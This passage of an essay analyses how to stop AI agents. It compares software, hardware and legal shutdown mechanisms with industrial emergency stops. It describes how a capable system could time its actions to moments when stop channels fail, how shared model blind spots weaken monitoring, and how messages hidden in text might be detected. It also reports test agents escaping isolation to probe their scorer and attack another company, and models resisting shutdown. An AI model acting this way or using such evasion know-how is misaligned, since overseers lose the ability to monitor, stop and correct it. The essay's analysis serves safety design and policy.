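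Monitoring is changing in a similar way. The Singapore Consensus, an international statement of research priorities (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026), notes that leading developers increasingly use AI to oversee AI, including for safety evaluations. It warns that people may find it hard to understand and verify the oversight system itself. When Anthropic searched its records for incidents like the four above, it first used an AI agent to scan roughly 141,000 transcripts. That search missed a set of transcripts, including one with an incident from January 2026 that staff found only in August. In the wider search that followed, a simple scan for signs of internet access narrowed 481 million transcripts to 9.2 million, which Claude then reviewed.

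Anthropic could hardly have had people read 9.2 million transcripts. The first stage also gave some protection, because it searched for things such as web addresses, which can be found without relying on a model's judgement. But the second stage used Claude to judge Claude models' behaviour. If those models share a blind spot, having Claude read more transcripts won't reveal it. Having another company's model review a sample of the transcripts would add a little diversity.

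### A system that chooses its moment

The calculation assumes that the need for a stop arises at random, but a capable system working against its stop could choose when to act. If both channels are out of order for one ten-thousandth of the time, that is a little under an hour a year. At one thousandth, it is almost nine hours. An accident will hardly ever happen in those hours, but a system that could detect them might wait for them. It could also choose its target and do something that no later stop can reverse.

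Human attackers pose the same problem for a plant's shutdown system, as in the Triton attack, but they first have to break in. The web shop's agent already has credentials, works on the server every day and may have read the documentation.

It is uncertain how far this applies to present systems. Perez stresses that the experiments show that resistance is possible, not that it is common. In one benchmark with realistic and harmless scenarios, resisting shutdown was among the least frequent kinds of misbehaviour, at about 16 per cent. Rein (2026) writes in METR's *AI systems could cover up misbehavior* that AI systems still seem fairly bad at hiding misbehaviour from human reviewers, and that recent incidents left much evidence in logs and in the models' written reasoning. But Perez cites the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith's argument that a more capable system might attempt only misbehaviour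 that people would fail to detect, in which case a year with few incidents would be weak evidence of safety.

One reply is to limit the agent's access before anybody needs to stop it, so that the protection does not depend on timing. If the web shop's agent has never had the right to issue refunds, it can't issue one even when both channels fail. Perez notes that OWASP, which publishes a standard catalogue of software risks, lists excessive permissions among the leading risks of applications built on language models. OWASP recommends granting only the permissions a task needs and requiring human approval for actions with serious consequences. Bengio and colleagues call the same idea least privilege and list it first among their ten principles for managing agents.

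Limits on access can fail too. The models in Anthropic's tests were supposed to have no internet access. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributes recent incidents involving the company's models partly to a failure of operational security and partly to the models' motivated reasoning and willingness to do harm for the sake of a narrow task. Better operational security might have prevented the misconfiguration regardless of what the models were willing to do. But narrow permissions also limit how much maintenance an agent can do, so the people running it will be tempted to widen them whenever it gets stuck.

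The other solution is to make the channels so different that no single weakness disables both. Channel A depends on the shop's own gateway and identity system, and channel B depends on a different company's staff and the provider's control plane. The shop might add a slow third channel that uses no software, by arranging for the provider's technicians to disconnect the server when a person they know telephones. It can also hide the channels' status and test dates from the agent, so that the agent cannot tell when a channel is down.

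Diversity makes the stop harder to defeat, but nobody can say by what factor. I would still keep the failure rates.

Failure rates cover outages, expired accounts and wrong settings, which can disable a stop without any action by the agent. They are only a best case when the agent can choose when to act. A stop channel that fails one monthly test in ten will do no better against such an agent, so the rate can rule out a bad design but cannot prove that a design is good.

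### Noticing in time

Neither channel does anything until a person or a program triggers it. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) distinguishes asynchronous monitoring, which reviews what agents have already done, from measures that block an action, such as sandboxes and some classifiers. Asynchronous monitoring can only limit harm that is still going on, so its value depends on how quickly it leads to a stop.

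Rein links to a case at OpenAI in which a monitoring system flagged an agent's behaviour within 15 minutes and a person began to review it three minutes later, but the run continued for another two and a half hours. Conveyor operators are allowed to press the stop button before working out what is wrong. The web shop could adopt the same rule, with whoever is on duty stopping the agent first and investigating afterwards. This is reasonable for a maintenance agent, whose work can wait, but less so for one that keeps an essential service running.

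Monitoring can sometimes warn of harm before it happens. Perez cites a study of agents that drift from their task in small steps that each look sensible. A simple monitor detected about 95 per cent of the violations, on average almost four steps before they occurred. Four steps may be enough warning if the monitor can trigger channel A by itself, but a person would probably be too late.

The monitor also has to cover every agent. *Anthropic Risk Report* (thezvi, 2026) lists, among the company's disclosures, an instance in which unrestricted agents with access to sensitive resources ran without monitoring. The web shop could guard against this by having the renewal service extend an agent's credentials only while the monitor confirms that it is receiving that agent's records. An unmonitored agent would then lose its access within fifteen minutes. The drawback is that every fault in the monitor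 would also stop the agent's work.

The monitor is no more reliable than the records it reads. Rein argues that developers should treat an agent's transcripts, reasoning and other output as untrusted, and secure the systems that record and display them as carefully as any other critical system. So for the web shop, the gateway's own traffic count is better evidence of what the agent sent than the agent's account.

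A model is misaligned when it pursues aims its developer did not intend. In its report, Anthropic considers catastrophic harm from misalignment likely to be mitigated if the misalignment is known, but only "somewhat likely" to be mitigated if the misalignment is unknown and pervades the model's behaviour.

The trigger may therefore be the weakest part of a stop, since a monitor is least dependable when nobody knows what to look for. Anthropic also lists as a limitation of its assessment that relevant capabilities could change suddenly as models grow. Monitors might then have to detect behaviour that is better hidden than anything they have been tested on.

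Outsiders have begun to check such assessments. In October, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) examined this part of the report for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They describe their review as relatively lightweight and based only on Anthropic's internal version of the report, so it did not test the monitoring itself. Anthropic could veto or redact the review, but it redacted nothing and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions. Later reviews should be more independent. Anthropic announced on 15 October 2026 that it had begun to give six METR staff nearly the same access to its internal tools as its own risk assessment team, and that it had no veto over the publication of their risk analysis, according to a Japanese online newspaper (春夏冬, 2026, *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず*).

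## Off-switches in processors and power supplies

The web shop's two channels both end in software, since the gateway, the identity system and the provider's control plane are all programs running on operating systems. An agent that gained influence over one of those operating systems might keep its access, or keep its server running, after the administrator pressed stop. Some designers therefore want a final element that no program can reach.

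On a server, the agent program runs on an operating system, the operating system runs on the processor's circuits, and the circuits need electric power. An agent with administrator rights can end a monitoring program on the same server, but it can't change the processor's circuits or hold a hard-wired circuit-breaker closed. *Hardware Mechanisms to Dynamically Throttle AI Performance* (Ma and Forzani, 2026) describes such an agent as an insider threat, because it needs broad permissions to be useful and runs in the same software as the restrictions on it.

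However, putting the final element in the circuits or the power supply protects only that element. The signal that triggers it may still have to pass through software.

### The red button in the computer room

Many data centres have an emergency power-off, typically a button near the door that cuts the electricity to the whole room. Its origins go back to the 1950s, when IBM published building specifications for its mainframe rooms, including its own wiring methods, according to *Never push the Big Red Button (New York City subway failure)*, a 2021 post on a mailing list for network operators. After a fire at the Pentagon destroyed three IBM mainframes in 1959, the US National Fire Protection Association drew up rules for computer rooms.

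The present rule is in Article 645 of the association's National Electrical Code, NFPA 70. It lets builders lay cables under a raised floor with fewer fixings than usual and insulation that is less fire-resistant. In return, they must provide a way to disconnect all the electronic equipment in the room, or in a designated zone of it, along with its dedicated cooling. Builders who follow the ordinary wiring rules don't have to install the disconnect.

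The emergency power-off button is mainly for firefighters. Consulting-Specifying Engineer's *EPO or No*, a trade article on the 2005 edition of the code, explains that firefighters can cut power to a normal building by tripping the main breaker. In a data centre, doing so may only start the generators or switch the load to batteries, so the button has to disconnect those sources too.

The article also repeats familiar stories of untrained staff pressing the button, or boxes stacked by the entrance setting it off. These anecdotes don't show how often such accidents happen, but they influenced the code. Earlier editions required the controls to be at the principal exit doors. TechTarget's *Data center EPO vulnerability fixed in 2011 National Electrical Code* (2010) reports that the 2011 edition let owners negotiate another location with the local authority, to reduce accidental and malicious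 power cuts.

Some owners can omit the button even in an Article 645 room. According to EC&M's *Emergency Power Off Systems Explained* (2018), the exception covers systems that must run continuously for public safety, national security or business continuity. The owner needs an approved procedure for cutting the power, qualified people available at all hours, smoke detection, fire suppression and suitable cables.

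### Processors that need a licence

A smuggled AI chip may end up somewhere unknown to the regulators enforcing export controls, who then couldn't switch it off by hand. *Secure, Governable Chips* (Aarne, Fist and Withers, 2024), a report for the Washington think tank CNAS, proposes building a security module into each data-centre AI chip. The module would block the chip unless it had up-to-date firmware (the built-in software that operates it) and, where required, a current operating licence, which the manufacturer or a regulator would renew periodically.

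Parts of this mechanism already exist in chips. iPhones use similar mechanisms to keep out unauthorised applications, and Google uses them to check remotely that the chips in its data centres are sound. But commercial versions are not usually built to resist a well-funded attacker with physical access to the chip, and if the mechanism sits in a single module, the attacker has only that module to target.

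Petrie (2025), in *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute*, proposes thousands of small "security blocks" across the chip instead. Each block does a simple but essential task, such as adding numbers or directing data left or right, and works only when authorised. One idle block can spoil the whole computation, so an attacker would have to defeat most of them without damaging the circuits around them.

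When the chip powers up, each block has a usage allowance of zero. The block generates a random number, called a nonce, and sends it to the licensing authority, probably through the owner's network. The authority signs a licence for that nonce with a secret key and sends the licence back. The block checks the signature against a public key built permanently into its circuit and, if the signature is valid, raises its allowance. Every operation then uses one unit of the allowance, and the block stops working when none is left.

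The nonce prevents anyone from reusing an old licence. Petrie considers a million chips with a thousand blocks each, where each block's licence is renewed twice a day for five years, which makes about 3.7 trillion licences (Petrie's own figure of 36 trillion is ten times too high). With a 128-bit nonce, the chance of a new nonce matching an old one is about 10⁻²⁶.

Each block needs fewer than 40,000 transistors, so 10,000 blocks would use about half a per cent of the 80 billion transistors in an Nvidia H100, a common AI chip. Petrie also suggests mixing designs in case one has a hidden weakness. Some blocks could use a different kind of cryptography, and others could use no cryptography, relying instead on a long list of secret bits shared with the authority in advance.

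### A message from an outside monitor

In his April 2026 thesis, *Hardware-Enforced AI Kill-Switch via Trusted Monitor*, Princeton University student Joseph Forzani adds a small module to a graphics processor, the kind of chip that runs most AI models. The module disables or slows the processor when a trusted monitor outside the system sends it a 64-byte message.

The module reads data as it moves from the processor's cache to main memory, at a point that neither the operating system nor the model can observe. When the message appears there, the module checks it with a secret key stored on the chip. It also compares a counter in the message with its own, so resending an old message has no effect.

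Forzani wrote the module as a detailed circuit description and tested it in two graphics processor designs, TinyGPU and VortexGPU. It accepted genuine messages, rejected repeated ones and switched the processor's state as intended. Checking a message took about 1,376 clock cycles, or roughly a microsecond at the speed of a data-centre chip. The module would occupy less than a millionth of the chip's area, about the same as two of Petrie's blocks.

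The message still has to reach its destination, and Forzani tried hiding it in ordinary sentences. A language model converts text into long lists of numbers that represent its meaning. In this scheme those numbers carry the message, so only a full run of a model can recover it. Presumably the aim is to prevent software along the way from recognising and dropping it. Forzani found two weaknesses. A program that measures how predictable a text is can pick out the sentences, and the decoding leaves a pattern of activity that differs from normal use.

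Delivered this way, the stop has the same flaw as a conveyor button wired to an ordinary controller input. The software can't reach the final element, but the trigger passes through the machine it is supposed to stop. A dedicated wire from the monitor to the module would avoid this. In their later paper, Ma and Forzani require the trigger path to have the same protection as the circuit it operates.

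### Slowing the processor down

That paper, published in July 2026 with two Princeton colleagues, is about slowing AI down rather than switching it off. The engineers argue that a full shutdown disrupts everything else on the chip and creates a single point of failure. They simulated an Nvidia A100, an older data-centre chip, and restricted different parts of its memory system while it ran typical language-model calculations.

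A language model first reads the whole prompt and then writes its answer piece by piece, and the two phases depend on different parts of the chip. Cutting the second-level cache, a store of recently used data, to an eighth of its size reduced reading speed by 80 per cent but writing speed by only 3 per cent. Making the same cache respond eight times more slowly reduced writing speed by 80 per cent and reading speed by 3 per cent. To slow the model in both phases, a monitor therefore has to use both methods.

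The restrictions take effect within one cycle, and in tests during the reading phase, performance settled after 5,000 to 80,000 cycles. At the A100's clock speed, 80,000 cycles take 57 microseconds, not the 50 milliseconds given in the paper. Six other kinds of program, including scientific calculations and graphics, mostly slowed down far less. The main exception was a physics simulation that relies on the chip's shared memory, which one of the methods restricts. That method came from another Princeton thesis, Malek's *The AI Kill Switch* (2026).

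A slowed model can still do damage. Suppose a model writes 50 tokens (pieces of words) a second and needs 20 to order the deletion of a database. At full speed that takes 0.4 seconds, and at a fifth of the speed it takes two. Throttling gives people more time to stop a break-in that needs hours of computation, but hardly any more to stop a single short command.

### Comparison with a monitored contactor

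The table compares these designs with the conveyor's pair of monitored contactors.

| Design | If the signal is lost | Redundancy | How to confirm the stop | What software can reach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two monitored contactors | the motor stops | either contactor is enough | mirror contacts | nothing in the stop circuit |
| Emergency power-off | depends on the wiring | every power source has to be disconnected | measure the supply to the racks | nothing, if hard-wired |
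| CNAS's security module | the chip stops when the licence expires | one module per chip | observe the chip from outside | possibly the firmware |
| Petrie's blocks | the chip stops when the allowance runs out | thousands of blocks, with few keys | observe the chip from outside | the authority's computers |
| Forzani's module | the chip keeps running | one module | observe the chip from outside | possibly the message on its way |

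Only the licence schemes are fail-safe in the way a contactor is. Forzani's module acts only when it receives a message, so anything that blocks the message also blocks the stop. Some emergency power-off buttons have the same weakness. They send current to a coil that trips a breaker, so a broken wire disables them. Owners who fear accidental shutdowns may well prefer this design.

The licence schemes fail safe, but they are slow to stop a chip. Petrie suggests licences that last for days, so that a network fault doesn't idle the chips. The authority can't take back an allowance it has granted, and the allowance counts operations rather than hours, so a licence lasts longer on a lightly used chip. If a model begins to do harm an hour after a renewal, refusing the next licence won't stop it until the current allowance is used up.

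A power cut could make up for this. Petrie's blocks lose their allowance when the chip loses power, so somebody could press the emergency power-off and tell the authority to refuse new licences. The power cut would stop the chips at once, and the empty allowance would serve as the latch. But after any ordinary power failure, every chip would also have to wait for a new licence.

Forzani's module toggles between states. If any valid message reverses the current state, two administrators who each send one to stop the processor could accidentally restart it. ISO's rule for emergency stops, which makes resetting a separate, deliberate act, would be safer here.

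Redundancy also works differently in a power supply. The conveyor's contactors are in series, so opening either one stops the belt, but a data centre's power sources are in parallel, so the breakers on all of them have to open. If each breaker fails to open once in 100 attempts, and the failures are independent, a room with three separate sources would keep some power in about three of every 100 shutdown attempts.

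Petrie's blocks are more like thousands of contactors in series, which makes them hard to test. If an attacker had defeated 2,000 of 10,000 blocks, the chip would still stop whenever the authority refused a licence, so a test would not reveal the attack. Similarly, the conveyor's button still stops the conveyor when one contactor is welded, so pressing it doesn't reveal the fault. To detect defeated blocks, each block would have to report its own refusal. Petrie suggests that future blocks could sign a record of the computations they have allowed, which might be adapted for this.

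### What exists and what is only proposed

Emergency power-off buttons have been in use for decades. The most systematic assessment of designs inside the chip is *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), by Samar Ansari of the University of Chester. It rates each of twenty mechanisms as deployable now, near-term, in need of research and development, or speculative.

Cloud providers can already suspend a customer's account or refuse to allocate processors, so Ansari rates these measures as deployable now. Ansari rates off-switches in hardware as needing research and development, meaning they are technically plausible but have no working prototype. Remote disablement gets the same technical rating, but Ansari considers it politically speculative because few countries would want a foreign power to be able to switch off their computers.

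Part of the licence idea is closer to practical use. Ansari notes that the H100 already verifies its firmware at start-up and can prove to a remote party which firmware it is running. A study by RAND, an American research organisation, describes a scheme in which a chip's performance falls to 1 per cent of normal when its licence expires, and compares the scheme to a commercial Intel product that unlocks processor features for a fee.

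CNAS estimated that leading firms would need 18 months to four years to develop secure versions. According to Ansari, the same researchers expected it would take another four years for enough of the new chips to come into use. If the work had begun when the review appeared in April 2026, enough chips would be in use some time between late 2031 and 2034, and AI models have changed a great deal in much less time.

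Ansari also doubts that 40,000 transistors are enough for one of Petrie's blocks. Protecting the block against an attacker who measures its power use, or disturbs its voltage at the right moment, takes extra circuitry. Against governments with specialised laboratories, Ansari thinks it is more realistic to ensure that tampering leaves evidence than to build a chip nobody can alter.

These ratings assume an opponent who may own the chip, so they may be too pessimistic for a company that wants to stop its own agent. The company's guards can prevent physical tampering with the servers, such as with ion beams, so the stop only has to withstand software. Forzani's thesis, dated six days after the review, is also a step towards a prototype, though a tested circuit description is still far from a manufactured chip.

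### Keys and updates as shared causes

Having thousands of blocks gives no protection against a stolen signing key, because every block that checks licences against that key will accept any licence the thief signs. In the terms of the machine standards, this failure has a common cause factor close to 100 per cent. Destroying all copies of the key by accident would be just as serious, because the chips could never run again.

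Petrie proposes keeping backups in separate places, requiring several parties to sign together, and giving each batch of chips a different key. For example, if any three of five keyholders can issue a licence, a thief has to steal three keys, and the chips become useless only if a disaster destroys three. If that many keys are stolen or destroyed, having a different key for each batch limits how many chips are affected.

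Updates raise a similar problem. CNAS wants the security module to force owners to install corrected firmware, which would close security holes quickly. But one faulty update could then idle every chip, and an attacker who could sign updates could unlock them all. Petrie avoids this by building the logic and the public keys into the circuit, but then nobody can repair a mistake after manufacture. I would accept that limitation for a block with one simple job, but not for a module that also enforces export rules, which change.

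A working off-switch is also a target for attack. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025) lists among its open questions how to protect an off-switch from human hackers and from a misaligned AI that might use it to shut down other AI systems.

### Bystanders, false trips and copies

A single off-switch may interrupt the work of many people who have done nothing wrong. On 12 June 2026 the US government ordered Anthropic to bar foreign nationals from two of its models. According to Perez, the company could not sort its users by nationality, so it withdrew the models from everyone until 1 July. Anthropic made that stop as the models' provider, and a circuit in a processor has even less information than a provider about whose work it is interrupting.

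Designers can limit the effect on other equipment and programs. Article 645 allows a separate disconnect for each zone of a room, and Ma and Forzani's restrictions mostly spare programs other than AI. But most of the other programs on an AI processor are also AI, and the restrictions would apply equally to a hospital's model and a dangerous one. Licensing particular models, as Petrie suggests, would be more precise, if someone can work out how a block should identify a model.

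False trips are a more practical worry. A needless trip stops a packing hall for a few minutes, but it can take a data centre's customers offline for hours. The history of the emergency power-off suggests that when a mistaken stop is this disruptive, owners move the switch, choose wiring that doesn't require it, or qualify for the exception. Covering the button helps, as does slowing the chip first and stopping it only after a person has looked, but both measures also delay a stop that is really needed.

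Stopping one processor doesn't stop a copy of the model running on another. Licences handle this better than a power button, because a chip whose licence isn't renewed stops wherever it is. CNAS points out that only a few countries control the supply chain for the most advanced chips, so they could agree to build the licensing mechanism into all such chips.

The authority would still have to know which chips to refuse, and older chips would keep working without a licence. Barnett and Scher suggest that one sign of danger would be a model so capable that no off-switch could work once its developer released it for anyone to copy. Developers may not always need large data centres for training. Ansari cites start-ups that have trained models of up to ten billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a neural network) on computers spread across continents and linked at ordinary internet speeds.

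## The OpenAI incident of July 2026 and what AI law asks of a stop

In July 2026, several hundred AI agents that OpenAI was testing reached the open internet and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for other developers. Hugging Face's defences stopped them, and no AI law played a part. AI laws and bills mention stopping AI systems, but they contain little on whether a stop must work when the system interferes with it.

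### Twelve hundred agents meant to be isolated

OpenAI was measuring how well its models could hack, with some safeguards reduced. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) quotes the company as saying that the test "prompts models to pursue advanced exploitation". OpenAI's first statement, on 21 July, described a single system that had strayed in pursuit of its goal. Fuller accounts followed on 26 August in a technical report by OpenAI and a brief independent investigation by METR and Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies how to control AI systems.

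Perez summarises both. OpenAI meant to keep about 1,200 agents isolated from one another, but the agents found a way to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages on a board they had set up. About 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face. The investigators thought the agents were mainly trying to find out how their automated scorer worked. That goal is closer to the drive to finish a task that Ladish describes than to a wish to survive.

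Failed isolation makes a group of agents harder to stop. If 1,200 isolated agents each had a one-in-a-thousand chance of attacking a stranger's systems, staff would expect about one attacker and could stop it. Once the agents could read one another's messages, one plan could spread to hundreds of them. Stopping a few would have achieved little, because the others could have continued from what was already on the board.

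### Which stop acted

Hugging Face detected the intrusion and ended it without knowing where it came from. OpenAI traced it to its own agents four days later.

This stop was independent of OpenAI because Hugging Face ran it with its own staff and accounts, so a mistake in OpenAI's test environment could not disable it. It was less independent of the attacking agents, which had already compromised part of Hugging Face's infrastructure and might have gone on to disable the tools detecting them. OpenAI's July statement credits Hugging Face's "security team and agents", so AI did some of the defending. If the defending agents had run on the same model as the attacking ones, both could have shared a blind spot.

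It was also only a partial stop, because Hugging Face could shut the intruders out of its own systems but had no control over the computers they ran on. OpenAI could shut down the agents, but for four days it did not know they were behind the break-in. In the conveyor's terms, one company had the trigger and the other had the contactor, with no wire connecting them. A victim with weaker defences might not have noticed the break-in.

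A trip inside the test environment would not have needed that wire. If agents are supposed to have no internet access, a gateway outside their control can cut them off as soon as it detects any traffic from them to the internet. If the gateway tripped by mistake, OpenAI would lose a test run.

### The stop button in the EU's AI Act

Article 14(4)(e) of the AI Act applies to high-risk systems, such as those that sort job applicants or help run the electricity supply. The provider must enable the people overseeing such a system to interrupt it "through a 'stop' button or a similar procedure" that brings it to a halt in a safe state.

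Suppose an electricity company's agent had only a stop file like the web shop's, which the model could delete with a command. Using the stop file would still be a procedure that halts the system, and the wording of Article 14(4)(e) does not clearly exclude it.

According to Recital 73, part of the Act's explanatory introduction, oversight measures should, where appropriate, guarantee "in-built operational constraints that cannot be overridden by the system itself". Such a constraint would take priority over the system, and perhaps the system would also have to be unable to delete it. But a recital only guides the interpretation of the articles and imposes no duty of its own. "In-built" also suggests a constraint inside the system, whereas the conveyor's builder puts the stop outside the controller. Article 15 mentions backup and fail-safe plans, but only as ways a provider may make a system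 robust.

The EU's Machinery Directive is more direct. It requires that a fault in the control system's hardware or software not lead to a hazardous situation, and that nothing prevent a machine from stopping once someone has given the command. It leaves the method, such as the use of contactors or safety relays, to harmonised standards. The AI Act also relies on such standards, so one of them could still require a stop that the AI system cannot alter, but the article would give the standard's writers less to work from than the directive does.

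As adopted in 2024, the Act required most high-risk systems to comply from 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying this until December 2027 at the latest for uses such as hiring, and until August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as machines. The Act exempts most research and testing before a product reaches the market, so Article 14 probably wouldn't have covered a test like OpenAI's anyway.

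### California's "full shutdown"

California's SB 1047, which never became law, came closest to requiring a second channel. Developers of the most expensive models would have had to be able to promptly carry out a "full shutdown", which meant stopping the training and operation of the model and any modified versions under the developer's control. The definition did not require the shutdown to work even if the model interfered with it.

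However, SB 1047 would also have required companies that operate large computing clusters to be able to shut down the resources a customer was using to train or run such a model. If a developer rented computers from one of these companies, it would have had its own stop and its supplier would have had another, much like the web shop that gives channel B to an outside firm. The bill did not present this as redundancy, and a developer with its own data centres would have held both stops itself.

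Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024, objecting that it applied to models based on their size and cost rather than on how risky their uses were. But Kuang (2026), in *Newsom orders new AI safety rules for state agencies*, reports that on 18 September 2026 Newsom told two agencies to recommend how the state could require a kill switch. He also asked them how to extend incident reporting to cases in which developers lose control of a system.

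The recommendations came out on 18 November. They include letting state officials order an immediate emergency shutdown of AI systems they consider dangerous, according to Lost Coast Outpost's *Newsom Touts an AI Kill Switch to Halt Dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic Releases* (2026). Giving officials this power would not ensure that the shutdown works.

### The AI Kill Switch Act

The U.S. House bill *AI Kill Switch Act* (H.R. 9917, 2026) is the most detailed of these texts. Ted Lieu (Democrat, California) and Nathaniel Moran (Republican, Texas) introduced it on 23 July, two days after OpenAI's disclosure. The sponsors' draft is dated 13 July, so they had written most or all of it before the public knew of the break-in, although press reports connected the two events.

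The bill would cover AI systems that took more than $100 million of computing power to develop, at the market price of cloud computing. The company must also offer the system to others and have earned at least $500 million from it in the previous calendar year. Within 90 days of enactment, the Department of Homeland Security would have to issue rules requiring such companies to maintain the technical capability to:

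- stop the model from producing output
- end users' access to it
- suspend particular accounts or patterns of use
- shut the system down

Companies would have 15 days to report a "covered incident". The term includes sabotage of a lawful shutdown instruction, concealment from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism, and unintended conduct that kills at least ten people or causes $100 million in damage. It also includes a "loss-of-control scenario", in which a system pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend.

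Once the department determined that such an incident had occurred, it could order the company to act, after consulting the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence. The company could ask for reconsideration within 48 hours and go to a federal appeals court within 60 days, but asking for reconsideration would not suspend the order. Penalties would reach $2 million a day for ordinary violations and $20 million a day for violating the provisions on emergency orders. For a company that only just meets the revenue threshold, the higher penalty would equal a year's revenue from the system after 25 days.

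The table compares the bill with the conveyor's stop.

| The conveyor's stop | Nearest provision in the bill |
|---|---|
| the controller cannot block the stop | none, but interference with a shutdown is a covered incident |
| mirror contacts show whether the power is off | the company confirms that it has carried out an order, and the department verifies this by audit, telemetry, inspection or other forensic review |
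| a welded contactor blocks the next start | a technical defect is no violation if the company corrects it within 30 days of discovery |
| engineers test each channel with deliberate faults | none |
| a person resets the stop before any restart | none |

The bill's drafters clearly expected that a system might resist a shutdown, and they treated resistance as something to report and respond to. If a model sabotages its shutdown mechanism, the department can order the company to shut the model down, but the company may have no other mechanism for doing so.

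The Washington Examiner's *An ‘AI kill switch’ won’t stop doomsday. It will cause it* (2026), an opinion piece against the bill, opens with a rogue AI that has changed the passwords on its own servers and locked out the people trying to stop it. Changing the passwords would defeat a stop that depends on them, but not one that a cloud provider operates through separate accounts. A company could comply with the bill's wording using either kind of stop.

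In practice, the duty to stop output would often lead to an outside stop, because a provider normally stops output on its own servers, which a customer's agent cannot reach. The exception is agents that AI companies use internally, which may have broad rights over those servers.

The 30-day allowance is harder to defend. It suits a paperwork error, but a company that finds its shutdown doesn't work could keep the model running for a month without violating the law. The 30 days also begin only when the company discovers the defect, and since the bill requires no tests, a company that never tests its stop may never discover it. The department could perhaps require tests through its rules, but the bill doesn't oblige it to, and the standards it would have to publish within 180 days are voluntary.

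In late November the bill was still in the House Committee on Homeland Security, according to Broadband Breakfast. Lieu wants Congress to pass it before the current term ends in January. Otherwise, the sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

### Whether the bill would have covered the July incident

An incident is covered only if it happens "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing". Red-teaming means attacking a system on purpose to find its weaknesses. Broadband Breakfast points out that the break-in began inside such a test and that OpenAI had not released the model.

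The exclusion makes sense because researchers deliberately give models the chance to sabotage a shutdown, as Palisade did, and companies might run fewer of these tests if the government treated every successful sabotage as an incident. The bill defines red-teaming as taking place in a controlled environment, so one could argue that the exclusion ended when the agents reached the internet. But the bill doesn't define "other structured testing", and OpenAI's lawyers could argue that the attack was still part of a structured test. The drafters could settle this by ending the exclusion as soon as a test affects anyone outside it.

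The revenue threshold creates another gap, because an unreleased model has earned nothing. On a literal reading, even a model released in June would not be covered until the following January, because it had no revenue in the previous calendar year. However, a court might treat a new version as the same technology as the old one, and the department may update the definitions every year.

Even if the bill had applied, the department could only have sent an order to the company responsible, and for four days nobody knew which company that was.

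### Forty instruments and 1,213 incidents

Perez examined forty AI governance instruments from the United States, Europe, China, Korea and Vietnam. Only seven contain binding requirements on stopping. None of them fully explains how several parties should coordinate a stop, what evidence they must preserve, or when the system may run again. The Kill Switch Act would do better than most on preserving evidence, since it would require a company under an order to keep the model and its records.

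The rules on restarting are the least developed, and the US government order that led Anthropic to withdraw two models in June 2026 showed why they matter. The government disclosed no specific finding to justify the order. Anthropic restored access in stages, after training a classifier to block the bypass that had caused the concern. Those were sensible conditions for a reset, but no statute required them. Anthropic accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe deployments, provided the process is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts".

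Perez also studied about 1,400 reported incidents of harm from AI. Two language models from different companies classified each incident separately under rules fixed in advance, which guards against one model's errors but not against errors that both make. In roughly 80 per cent of the 1,213 incidents retained, nobody stopped the system. Where a stop would have been possible, the missing element was mostly legal or institutional for informational, economic and societal harms, and mostly technical for physical harms and incidents involving agents.

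Bengio and colleagues come closer than most of the statutes to how a machine builder thinks, because they allow for a controller that works against its stop. In their statement, they call systems that resist oversight and undermine control a major challenge to safety testing, and they call for control methods that hold up better against such systems. Interruptibility is the eighth of their ten principles for managing agents, separate from human oversight, which is the tenth. They also divide responsibility among developers, deployers, cloud providers and open-source projects, because no single one of them can make an agent safe. But the statement is a scientific consensus, and no company has to follow it.

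### The dispute over mandates

The case for a mandate is that it would require companies to build a way to stop a model before anyone needs it. Without one, a company may wait until an emergency to do work that earns nothing. Lieu calls the bill "a common sense idea" and, according to Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026), wants it to prevent "catastrophic harm".

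Large providers can already switch their models off, as Anthropic did in June, which is one reply to the sponsors. But that stop cut off every user. Perez's incident study also supports the sponsors, since the missing element in agent incidents was usually the technical means to stop them.

Perez objects that a switch is only one part of a stop. Somebody also needs the authority to use it, evidence that justifies using it, and a way to coordinate with whoever controls the other places where the agent could be halted. In the Hugging Face incident, for example, the victim had the evidence, but OpenAI had the switch. Perez disagrees with the bill's supporters less than this objection suggests, because the first item in Perez's proposed reform is a duty to maintain the capacity to stop at each of those places. The other items include emergency powers over infrastructure, access to evidence for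 regulators and independent evaluators, and safeguards for when a stop fails.

*Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?* (Frazier and Klaassen, 2026) raises the more basic concern that it remains unclear who would use such a switch, what it would shut off and when that would be justified. ISO 13850 avoids most of this difficulty by letting anyone near a machine press the button, which works because a mistaken stop causes little disruption. A stop as blunt as Anthropic's causes far more, so people will argue about who may use it.

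Narrower stops would make the argument easier to settle. *AI Kill Switches* (Feldgoise, Chavez and Ji, 2026), a guide for policymakers from a Georgetown University research centre, suggests identifying the least disruptive measure that will halt the incident, who controls it, and how to verify that it has worked. It notes that stopping an agent that has escaped without its operator's knowledge may take a combination of broader measures and more coordination. OpenAI's test agents were among the easier cases while they were still inside the test. No customer depended on them, so OpenAI could have let any employee on duty stop them without asking permission. The Kill Switch Act excludes structured testing, where a mistaken stop would do the least harm.

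Other critics doubt that a national mandate can achieve much. DW observes that even if the bill passes, it will rely on the cooperation of private companies. The daily penalties address this for companies within reach of American courts, but do nothing about systems elsewhere. The British government rejected calls for a kill switch in September, and the headline of Hale (2026), *You're still going to be steamrolled by the super intelligences*, gives the objection that Britain would still be at the mercy of systems built in the United States. That is a reason to want an international agreement, but it doesn't count against making a company able to stop its own agents.

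### What a machine-style clause would add

A legislator who wanted a stop as independent as the conveyor builder's could add a short clause to a bill like H.R. 9917. The clause could, for example, require that the stop work without relying on the system being stopped, and that no change the system can make may prevent it. This would rule out the stop file but still let a company choose between a gateway, a cloud account and a circuit-breaker, as machinery law lets the builder choose the circuit.

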